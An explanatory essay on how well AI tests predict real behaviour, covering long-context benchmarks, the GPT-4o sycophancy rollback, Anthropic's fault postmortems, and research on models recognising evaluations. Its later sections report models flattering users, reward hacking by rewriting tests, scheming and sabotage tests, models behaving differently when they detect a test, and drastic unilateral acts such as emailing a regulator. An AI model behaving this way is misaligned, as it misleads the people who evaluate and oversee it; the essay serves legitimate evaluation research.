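GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored almost the same on short inputs. On long ones, Llama lost five sixths of its citation score while its needle score stayed at 100%. Failures on the needle test can also be misleading. In the last two rows, Gemini and Qwen had nearly the same needle score on long inputs, but only Gemini could still write answers with citations.

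Some of the realistic tasks also correlated poorly with one another. Writing with citations had some of the lowest correlations, perhaps because a model has to follow formatting instructions as well as find the facts. So, as with the trick tests for bias, being synthetic does not fully explain the needle test's low correlations. Yen and colleagues kept several of the harder synthetic tasks in their benchmark and suggest using them as a sanity check.

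### Perfect recall and poor summaries

Models from different companies differ in many ways at once. *CoPE* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) instead compares three versions of one model, Llama-3-8B, each extended from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens with a different method. The methods differ in how they represent word order. The model encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers by an angle that grows with the position. Some pairs rotate so slowly that they never complete a turn during the original training, so longer texts bring them to angles that did not occur in that training. RoPE, the standard method, keeps these slow rotations. Hard clipping removes some of them abruptly, and CoPE, the paper's own method, fades them out.

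| Tokens | Needle: RoPE | Needle: hard clipping | Needle: CoPE | Summaries: RoPE | Summaries: hard clipping | Summaries: CoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 29.2 | 25.7 | 29.8 |
| 32,000 | 98.7 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 21.8 | 18.6 | 32.8 |
| 64,000 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 11.1 | 6.9 | 30.9 |
| 256,000 | 60.5 | 57.0 | 78.5 | 9.1 | 8.6 | 32.4 |

Between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens, the standard model's summary score fell by 62%, while its needle score fell by a third of a percentage point. At 64,000 tokens, all three versions got nearly full marks on the needle test, although CoPE's summaries scored almost three times as high as the standard model's. The methods' needle scores differed clearly only at 256,000 tokens, four times the length they had been trained for.

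In Li and colleagues' results, the harder synthetic tests detected the difference between methods but gave little idea of its size. This supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that synthetic tasks are poor proxies for real performance. At 64,000 tokens, the needle test with distractors gave 99.7% for CoPE, 96.0% for RoPE and 89.3% for hard clipping, the same order as the summaries. A test of retrieving one value from a long list of labelled entries also gave that order, with scores of 31.4%, 24.2% and 11.2%. One of the realistic tasks, answering questions with retrieved passages, barely separated CoPE from RoPE, with scores of 63.2 and 62.8. All these results come from one fairly small model, tested by the people who invented CoPE.

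A synthetic test can also expose a weakness that standard benchmarks miss. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) compared Transformers, which can look back at every earlier token, with linear models, which compress them into a fixed-size memory. The linear models matched or beat the Transformers' average score on 13 standard benchmarks. But when asked for a birth year stated somewhere in a text of only 500 tokens, every linear model did worse than the Transformers of its size. The standard benchmarks mostly tested knowledge and skills that require reading very little text, so a model could do well on them even if it couldn't reliably retrieve a fact from a short text.

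One test in the same study was too hard to be useful. The models read three people's birth years, then three statements, each saying that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three. They had to combine two of these facts to work out a year. No model reliably beat guessing. As on SCAN, scores this low can't rank models, so a tester has to choose a difficulty at which the models get some items right and some wrong.

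### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests the update had passed.

OpenAI had run offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test inputs, on mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Its safety evaluations mostly covered what a malicious user could do. Experienced staff had also spent time talking to the model. In an A/B test, the company had given the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model.

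Some staff testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of them explicitly named as the problem. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, so it had no sycophancy score to weigh against the favourable results. It released the update because users had responded well to it.

The A/B test was about as natural as a test can be, with real users making their own requests, but it failed because of what it measured. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, a more sycophantic model will get better ratings. A larger A/B test with the same measures would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. The case therefore doesn't show that natural tests would have succeeded where synthetic ones failed. OpenAI also doesn't describe its offline evaluations as purely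 synthetic.

The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' approval was therefore part of both the new version's training and the A/B test used to evaluate it.

OpenAI had also tested the changes separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial. Separate tests can miss a fault that appears only when changes interact. For example, one change might make a model slightly warmer and another might make it slightly less likely to disagree. Each might be an improvement by itself, but together they could lead the model to praise a terrible plan.

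By Sunday 27 April, within days of the model's public release, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that it was not behaving as intended. That night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

Testers might have found the problem earlier with a minimal pair, by asking the old and new versions to judge the same business plan twice, once as the user's own idea and once as a stranger's. But someone would first have had to decide that sycophancy was worth measuring before each release.

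### A fault in one request out of 125

In August and early September 2025, three faults in the software that runs Claude for users made some of its replies worse. Such faults can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that the company normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers and early release to small groups, but that none of these caught the faults in time.

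The first fault began on 5 August. It sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, and at first it affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the fault much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

Suppose that a test suite sends n requests through the real service, and each has the same independent chance p of reaching a wrong server. The chance that at least one does is

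1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, a suite of 100 requests has about a 55% chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of triggering it at least once, and would miss it nearly half the time.

A test can also trigger the fault without detecting it, because a request that reaches the wrong server may still get a good reply. Anthropic attributes the failure of its evaluations partly to Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes. For illustration, the last column below uses a hypothetical rate of one wrong answer caused by the fault per ten misdirected requests.

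| Requests in the test | Chance of meeting the fault | Chance that it spoils at least one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 8% |
| 500 | 98% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 99.97% | 55% |

Even a spoiled answer is hard to recognise, because models make ordinary mistakes too. If Claude normally got 80% of a benchmark right but only 60% on the wrong servers, a fault that sent 0.8% of requests to those servers would lower the average score by 0.16 percentage points, to 79.84%. On a test with 1,000 items, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points.

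The number of items needed to detect a drop of δ between two independent runs is roughly

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²,

where p is now the benchmark score. The two constants set the risk of a false alarm at 5% and the chance of detecting a real drop at 80%. For p = 0.8 and δ = 0.0016, n is about 980,000 items in each run. At the worst hour's rate of 16%, the drop would be 3.2 points, and about 2,500 items would be enough. An average benchmark score is therefore a very poor instrument for finding a fault that affects few requests, though it can find the same fault once it has spread.

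The independence assumption was also false in this case. Anthropic's routing was "sticky": once a request had gone to a wrong server, later requests in the same conversation were likely to go there too. In the extreme case, where a whole conversation stays on one server, a hundred test requests in ten conversations would give only ten independent chances of meeting the fault. The probability of meeting it would then fall from 55% to about 8%. If the tests ran on separate servers that the fault did not affect, the probability would be zero. Anthropic has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users.

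Sticky routing also made complaints harder to interpret. A few users had one bad reply after another while others noticed nothing. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Two more faults appeared on 25 and 26 August and affected other models on different dates, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

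One of these later faults occasionally made Claude produce characters that made no sense in context, such as a Thai greeting in the middle of an English reply. A structural test suits this fault well, because a program can look for unexpected characters without judging the rest of the answer. Anthropic added such a test afterwards. The other fault sometimes removed the most probable next token from the model's choices. Whether this happened depended on factors such as which operations had just run and whether engineers had debugging tools switched on, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Repeating a prompt under test conditions might therefore never reproduce what a user had seen.

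Users' reports eventually led Anthropic to the faults. The first came in early August but looked like the usual variation in feedback, and the company began investigating only late in the month, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's real traffic contained plenty of examples of the faults, but its engineers often couldn't examine them because privacy controls restrict when they may read users' conversations with Claude, particularly those not submitted as feedback.

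### A bug that appeared after an hour's pause

Users of Claude Code complained again in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. One was a reduction in the default amount of reasoning, which Anthropic made on 4 March because its evaluations showed slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users disliked the trade, and the company reversed it on 7 April. The evaluations had detected the drop in quality, but they couldn't show how much quality users would give up for speed.

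The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can refer to why it made an edit. From 26 March, the software was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, it deleted reasoning at every later turn as well. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier decisions, and users noticed that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools.

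The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, unit tests (which check one piece of a program), end-to-end tests (which run the whole program) and automated verification. Staff had also used the product. Anthropic doesn't publish the tests, but the nature of the bug suggests how a test could miss it. On the first turn after a pause of more than an hour, the correct and faulty programs would do the same thing, because both should delete the old reasoning. They would differ only on later turns. To catch the bug, a test would need a pause that long, several further turns, and a task in which losing the earlier reasoning made a difference.

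Internal use of the product differed from public use because Anthropic was running an unrelated experiment on its internal servers. A separate change to how the model's reasoning was displayed hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested builds meant for the public. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

The third change, introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and no more than 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no drop in performance in the evaluations it chose to run. After users complained, it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and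 Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

A word-counting program would have found the replies shorter, as intended, whether or not the code had got worse. The 3% figure is hard to assess because Anthropic gives no error bar and doesn't name the evaluation. By the formula above, detecting a drop of three percentage points from a score of 80% takes about 2,800 items in each of two independent runs, so a small suite could easily miss it.

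A broader suite is more likely to raise a false alarm. If a company runs 20 independent evaluations and nothing has changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a difference at the usual 5% level. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the drop appeared in two models, though the models are related and took the same test. The company could easily restore the old instructions, so withdrawing the change was reasonable even on fairly weak evidence.

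Anthropic says that users helped it find and fix the faults by sending feedback or posting examples that others could reproduce. In both of its reports, however, complaints were slow to reveal the faults. People also complain when nothing has changed, and the company at first had trouble telling the new complaints from the usual ones.

### When the test fails but the ability remains

A structural test can also suggest a decline in ability that hasn't happened. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one test, Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, and asked for code only. They sent each reply unedited to the site's automatic judge, which ran the code and checked its results.

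| Model | Unedited, March | Unedited, June | Extra text removed, March | Extra text removed, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% | 10% | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22% | 2% | 46% | 48% |

GPT-4's score on a programming test fell by 42 points between its March and June versions because the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, of the kind that make code display neatly in a chat window. The testing software ran the marks as part of the program, which caused errors. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, the June version scored 18 points higher than the March version.

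The first version of the study did not include that correction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had tested only whether the code would run as written, not whether it was correct. They distinguished a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). Later training can change behaviour a great deal while capability stays much the same.

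Narayanan and Kapoor had a stronger objection to another test, of whether GPT-4 could identify prime numbers. The first version of the study used 500 numbers, all of them prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. But a program could score 100% on this test by always answering "prime", or 0% by always answering "not prime", without doing any mathematics. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". They concluded that both versions were equally bad at the task.

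Chen and colleagues then repeated the test with 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June result supports the critics, because the model called about 99% of the numbers composite, which gets about half of a balanced set right. The March result is harder to reconcile with the critics' claim that the March version was also only guessing.

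The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. If the March version again recognised 97.6% of the primes, it must have recognised about 70% of the composites to reach 84.0% overall. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30 so that a model couldn't take shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues chose composites at random between 1,000 and 20,000, where roughly 95% of composites have a factor below 30. The March version could apparently tell that 16,450 is even, which is enough to answer correctly, but may have been guessing about numbers such as 1,147 (31 × 37).

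GPT-4 had certainly changed in how it responded to the prompt's request to think step by step. In March it wrote out steps, and its replies averaged 638 characters. In June it usually gave only an answer, and the average was four characters. Without the request for steps, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the March version's lead depended on its following that instruction. Narayanan and Kapoor confirmed that the June version skipped the steps but doubted that the March version's steps had involved real calculation. In one March reply, GPT-4 listed the possible divisors of 19,997 and then declared the number prime without showing any division. Chen and colleagues checked eight of the March replies by hand and judged the reasoning mostly sound.

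Strict format rules distorted other results in the same study, sometimes in favour of the newer model. On questions that required several searches of Wikipedia, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, at least partly because of formatting. In one example, the March version had found the right answer, but the surrounding software rejected the reply because it wasn't laid out as expected. In another test, the models had to give a yes-or-no answer in square brackets. The June version of GPT-4 still used the brackets, but its success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5% because it began the answer with a capital letter.

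The needle-in-a-haystack test has produced false alarms as well. Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* reported that the model found the needle only 27% of the time, but that this rose to 98% with a small change to the prompt, which began the model's reply with a phrase introducing the most relevant sentence in the text. According to The Decoder, this seemed to overcome the model's reluctance to answer from a single sentence, especially one that looked out of place. The original score was a poor measure of whether Claude 2.1 could find a sentence, though it showed how the model would respond to an odd sentence under the original prompt.

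Whether such a failure is a false alarm depends on what someone concludes from it. The LeetCode result was bad evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming, but good evidence that any product which ran GPT-4's replies unedited was about to break. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted this point, and added that users whose methods have stopped working will find little comfort in hearing that the ability is still there and only needs a different prompt.

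## Do models behave differently because they recognise a synthetic probe?

If a model recognises a staged test and behaves differently as a result, the test is a poor guide to how the model behaves in real use. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", and many worry that it makes models look safer than they are. The worry rests on three claims. There is strong evidence that models can tell tests from real use when asked, patchy evidence that they notice tests unprompted, and mixed evidence that noticing changes what they do.

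### Recognition when asked

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 as part of their work on deployment simulation. They compared its real ChatGPT conversations, replies it regenerated from real prefixes, and its transcripts from traditional tests. They used a separate call to GPT-5.2 to classify each whole transcript as real use or a test.

Two monitors also read the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote while producing the transcripts. One looked for explicit statements that the model was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The other looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone oversees or scores the model's work.

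| Source of transcripts | Classed as a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Regenerated conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (contest mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
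| OpenAI-Proof QA (question answering) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (programming) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

Scheming tests check whether a model secretly acts against the people in charge of it. Reward-hacking tests check whether it cheats, for example by changing a program's tests instead of fixing the program.

When asked, GPT-5.2 recognised nearly every test transcript, but most were easy to recognise. Its reasoning referred to obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Anyone shown a mathematics contest problem would probably call it a test too.

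Some of the 5% of real conversations that it classed as tests were hardly mistakes, because they mostly involved people informally testing the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

Even so, a 5% false-positive rate matters when tests are rare. If 100 of 100,000 conversations were tests and the classifier recognised 99 of them, it would also label about 5,000 real conversations as tests, so roughly 98% of the conversations it called tests would be real.

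### Noticing without being asked

The ability to recognise a test doesn't mean that a model thinks about it while working. GPT-5.2 classed almost every AIME transcript as a test when asked, but metagaming appeared in only 1.46% of them. (The zeros for alignment-test mentions are less informative, since AIME is not an alignment test.)

The 26.80% rate for scheming tests mostly reflects one of the fifteen tests, "Sabotage safety eval", which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts and had a rate of 43.68%. The published rates for the other fourteen give a combined rate of about 1.8%, and in eight of them no transcript mentioned an alignment test. The name "Sabotage safety eval" suggests that this test is about a safety evaluation, which may itself have led the model to think about evaluations.

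A model can also notice a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. When asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But unprompted mentions of a test fell from 11.0% with Opus 4.5 to 2.3% with Opus 4.6, so someone who counted only mentions would have concluded that awareness had dropped by about four fifths.

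The answers Opus 4.6 gave when asked afterwards don't establish how often it had already noticed that it was being tested, because the question may have prompted the thought. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats unprompted mentions as a lower bound on awareness, and the ability to recognise tests when asked as closer to an upper bound. This gives a range of 2.3% to roughly 45.5% for Opus 4.6.

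Researchers have tried to narrow this range by examining models' internal representations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that classifiers could tell tests from real use in every model it examined, with a best AUROC above 0.7. An AUROC of 0.7 means a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real prompt 70% of the time. But a classifier can succeed by detecting the format of an exam question, even if the model has not recognised the prompt as a test.

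To properly check a method for detecting test recognition, a researcher needs to know which individual prompts the model recognised as tests. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B to put "§" in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal state before the symbol appeared, using ten classifiers and two other kinds of method. None was reliably better than chance.

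The sign is an imperfect label for whether the model recognises a test. In one condition, it appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test, and 14.8% of real WildChat prompts. The model was apparently responding to questions that looked like exam questions, which is only one way to recognise a test. When the model was told in its instructions that it was in an evaluation, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%, so the sign does reflect recognition of a test to some extent.

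### Machine-written text as a confounder

A synthetic probe can distort a measurement even if the model never recognises that it is being tested. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, found this in membership-inference tests, which are used to infer whether a text was in a model's training data. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the text, because models tend to predict text better if they have trained on it.

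Naseh and Mireshghallah applied tests of whether a text was in the training data to an older model, GPT-Neo 2.7B. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a text from the training data gets a higher membership score than one from outside it. When both kinds of text were Wikipedia passages written by people, the simplest test had an AUROC of 0.66.

They then replaced the passages from outside the training data with text by another model, Llama 3.1, which continued each passage from its first 30 tokens. GPT-Neo had not trained on these texts either, but the AUC fell to 0.20, so in about four pairs out of five the test rated the machine-written text as more likely to be training data than the real training text. With continuations by GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.39.

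A membership test can wrongly classify model-written text as part of another model's training data, because language models generate words to which they assign high probability, and other models usually assign those words high probability too.

One version of the test, which adjusts the score for how well the text compresses, kept an AUC above 0.5 throughout. Naseh and Mireshghallah consider it more robust, but its AUC rose from 0.62 with human-written passages to 0.96 with passages by Llama 2. None of these passages was in the training data, so a test that measured only membership should have had about the same AUC with both. This version's score probably also depends on whether the text is machine-written, in a way that raises the AUC.

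The same problem could affect other scores that depend on a model's probabilities, including perplexity. If a model does better on a synthetic probe than on a natural one, a tester needs to rule out the effect of machine-written wording before attributing the difference to the model's skill or its awareness of a test.

### The realism win rate

If a model can't distinguish a test from real use, it can't behave differently because of the distinction. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measure how close a test comes to this with the realism win rate. A judge model sees one transcript from a test and one from real use, and decides which is more realistic. Repeating this with many real transcripts gives

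realism win rate = pairs in which the judge picks the test transcript / all pairs.

If the judge can't tell the two kinds apart, the rate should be 50%, or parity. A rate of 5% means the judge identifies the test in 95% of pairs.

In one of Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the test as the more realistic transcript 83% of the time. It could tell the two kinds apart fairly well but labelled them the wrong way round, so a rate far above 50% is not better than parity.

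Kissane and colleagues applied the measure to Petri, where an auditor model normally invents the target's instructions, tools and code. They gave the auditor a library of real ones to use or adapt. In each of their five scenarios, a user asks the target to fix a bug without changing the tests, but one test is impossible to pass. The target is reward hacking if it rewrites that test anyway.

Across 50 audits, the real material raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, the target and the judge. The real transcripts used for comparison were 25 of the first author's programming sessions, so the result may depend on what one person's sessions look like.

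The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. It rose slightly, with large error bars, when the researchers repeated the work with the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the target. This is some evidence against a strong effect of awareness, but the judge could still identify the more realistic audits in about two thirds of pairs. Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain which situation it is in.

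### When the scenario itself looks staged

Real tools and code helped much less in a scenario where the target learns that someone is about to shut it down. Audits using this scenario had a win rate near zero against a mixture of real conversations, even with real tools and code. Rewriting the scenario to make it more detailed and plausible raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real tools and code raised it to 19.3%.

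Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes two sources of such clues. Environment-driven clues come from poor simulation, such as tools that give inconsistent results. Task-driven clues come from the situation under test, such as a model's unusual access to secret information. A tester can remove environment-driven clues without changing the purpose of the test, but removing task-driven clues may remove the temptation the test is meant to study. In a survey of open-weight models, *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also found that evaluation awareness depended more on the plausibility of the task than on the realism of the scenario.

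When Sonnet 4.5 compared pairs of real transcripts, it rated harmful WildChat conversations as less realistic than ordinary programming sessions. A low win rate for a test about harm may therefore partly reflect the judge's tendency to rate harmful subjects as less realistic. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias, so the win rate also depends on which model is the judge.

In one experiment on chat-based audits for sycophancy, an auditor could get its messages from a model that had seen many real WildChat prompts. The realism win rate for the opening message alone rose from 23% to 47%, but the rate for full transcripts did not rise. The judge still objected to the harmful situations and to stories that developed too neatly.

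### Spending more computation on realism

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make every message that Petri's auditor sends more realistic. In their method, critique refinement, the auditor drafts four candidate messages. A copy of the target model criticises each one for looking like a test, the auditor revises it, and the copy chooses the more realistic of the two versions. After two such rounds, the four remaining messages are compared in pairs, and the auditor sends the winner to the target.

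They also ran target models inside the real software that programmers use with them, such as Claude Code for Anthropic's models. They call this set-up DISH and tested it only on programming scenarios. The table gives realism win rates, where 50% means parity. The two methods have separate baselines because they were tested on different scenarios.

| Target | Standard Petri | Critique refinement | Standard Petri, coding | DISH, coding |
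|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods raised the rate for every target in the table. DISH was tested on few scenarios, and only its gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. In the coding scenarios, combining DISH with a version of critique refinement gave the highest rate for every target, including 9% for GPT-5.5. Each target also judged its own audits, so a low rate may mean that the model is a good judge rather than that its audits were especially unrealistic.

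These rates are still far from parity, and harmful subjects don't explain all of the gap. The researchers also began audits with the first message of real programming sessions and compared each audit with the original session. This held the task fixed, but neither method alone reached 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. Williams and colleagues did come close to parity, reaching 49.5% for regenerated coding sessions with simulated tool results.

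Critique refinement takes extra computation, and as the auditor made its messages more realistic, it also drifted away from the behaviour it was supposed to test. On a 0-to-1 scale, a judge's score for how closely the audits followed their instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5, and by less for the other models. The gains in realism remained among audits that had stayed close to their instructions.

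### How fragile is the win rate?

The order of the two transcripts can change the judge's answer. Menon compared ten Petri transcripts with ten from WildChat and showed the judge each pair in both orders. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the test transcript's win rate was 30 to 43 percentage points higher when it came second. With Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points.

Suppose a test transcript wins 10% of pairs when it comes first and 46% when it comes second. A tester who always put it second would report a win rate close to 50%, while one who showed every pair in both orders would report 28%. Menon recommends balancing the order for this reason.

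Even with the order balanced, the judges' choices between paired transcripts didn't match their ratings of individual ones. Menon had them rate each transcript alone, from 0 (definitely synthetic) to 10 (definitely real). No test transcript had a higher average score than any real one, so these ratings predicted a win rate of 0% for the test transcripts. But Sonnet 4.5 picked the test transcript over the real one in 28% to 45% of pairs, depending on the scenario, and Opus 4.5 did so in 4.4% to 7%.

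Averaging several ratings removes some of the random variation that lets a test transcript win a single comparison, so the two methods needn't agree exactly. This effect is unlikely to explain a gap as large as Sonnet's, because its ratings of the two kinds of transcript were far apart. Seeing a second transcript seems to make the judge less certain about the first. It isn't clear which set-up is closer to a model's situation during a real test, when it sees only one conversation.

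Menon's sample was small and covered two kinds of scenario, but it still makes single win rates hard to interpret. Comparisons between methods are safer if they use the same judge, real transcripts and ordering. Position bias alone would not explain a rise from 4.6% to 32.8% under the same procedure, though it could affect the size of the rise, and a stronger judge might shrink it. In a pilot run with Opus 4.5, shutdown and scheming audits made with Kissane and colleagues' real material won none of 50 comparisons.

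### Does noticing change behaviour?

The most direct evidence comes from changing a model's awareness that it is being tested while keeping the test the same. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the research organisation FAR.AI's website, describes one such experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic suppressed some of the internal features that had become stronger during alignment training. When it suppressed those for "fake or suspicious content", the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more.

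This suggests that awareness of being tested had been making Sonnet 4.5 look safer. But a model that is worse at detecting suspicious content may also be worse at recognising that a request is harmful, which could increase misbehaviour even if the model was unaware of being tested.

Other researchers have edited a model's written reasoning to add or remove statements that it is in a test, producing a minimal pair. Donnelly and colleagues cite two such experiments. In one, by Schoen and colleagues, the edits changed how often models took covert actions. In the other, by Knecht and colleagues, the edits had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Both results can be right, since they concern different models and behaviours. Neither experiment covers test awareness that a model doesn't put into words.

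Studies without such edits are harder to interpret. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises work in which the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute concluded that models' stated awareness of being tested inflates their measured safety. Donnelly and colleagues describe the relationship as a correlation that often appears across models. Such a correlation could also arise if blatantly harmful requests are both easier to recognise as tests and easier to refuse.

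If recognising tests suppressed a lot of misbehaviour, making tests more realistic should usually reveal it. The results are mixed. Anthropic's changes for Petri 2.0 reduced Claude models' stated awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%, while rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most models. Several models took drastic action on their own initiative less often. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the revised scenarios made opportunities for such action less obvious, so the models missed or ignored them.

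With critique refinement, Ahlqvist and colleagues' general score for worrying behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. Changes in the scenarios could explain both the rises and the fall. Much of GPT-5.5's score in the standard audits came from drastic acts such as emailing a regulator, which it did when it found documented wrongdoing and couldn't reach anyone in charge. The more realistic audits didn't create that situation. Sonnet 4.6 refused in the standard audits, where the harm was announced openly, but went along with harm that arose gradually within routine work in the more realistic ones.

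Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite Gram, a similar auditing system for Google's Gemini models, in which sabotage fell to nearly zero when the environments were more realistic and had fewer nudges to misbehave. If the models had been hiding misbehaviour when they recognised a test, sabotage should have risen. But the result doesn't rule out an effect of awareness, because having fewer nudges would reduce sabotage anyway.

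The effect may also depend on what kind of test a model thinks it is in. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that different framings of the test affect behaviour differently, and that framing it as a test of capabilities predicts compliance. An overall rate of awareness would not show this difference.

Even a large effect on the transcripts where a model notices a test may have little influence on the total. If a is the share of transcripts in which it notices, the measured rate of misbehaviour is

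a × (rate when it notices) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't).

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of transcripts when it doesn't notice the test and in 2% when it does. If it notices in 2.3% of transcripts, the share in which Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked, the measured rate is 9.8%, so awareness barely affects the result. If it notices in 45.5%, the share Opus 4.6 identified as tests when asked, the measured rate is 6.4%, and the test misses more than a third of the misbehaviour. The true share of transcripts in which the model notices lies between 2.3% and 45.5%, but nobody can yet measure it more precisely.

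## Can a simulated user replace a real one?

A test can mislead if the user in it is easier to deal with than a real person, even when the model doesn't recognise it as a test. This matters most for agentic work. A customer-service agent, for example, has to find out which order is wrong, explain the rules, and get permission before changing anything. The customer's next message depends on the agent's last one, so a recorded conversation can't be used beyond the agent's first new reply, which is where deployment simulation stops. To test a whole conversation, testers need someone to answer the agent. Hiring people for every run is slow and expensive, so they usually have another language model play the user.

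### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent gets a list of company rules and tools for reading and changing a database of invented customers and orders. The simulated user, originally GPT-4, gets an instruction, hidden from the agent, that describes who the customer is and what they want. It sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls. The two exchange messages until the simulated user sends a stop signal.

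Software then computes the score,

r = r_action × r_output.

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed, such as the size of a refund. Each is otherwise 0. The conversation can take any course that meets these two conditions. This scoring works only if each instruction allows a single correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran trial conversations and rewrote the instructions until they found no ambiguity. An agent can still get full marks if it breaks a rule, for example by making the right change without asking the customer to confirm it.

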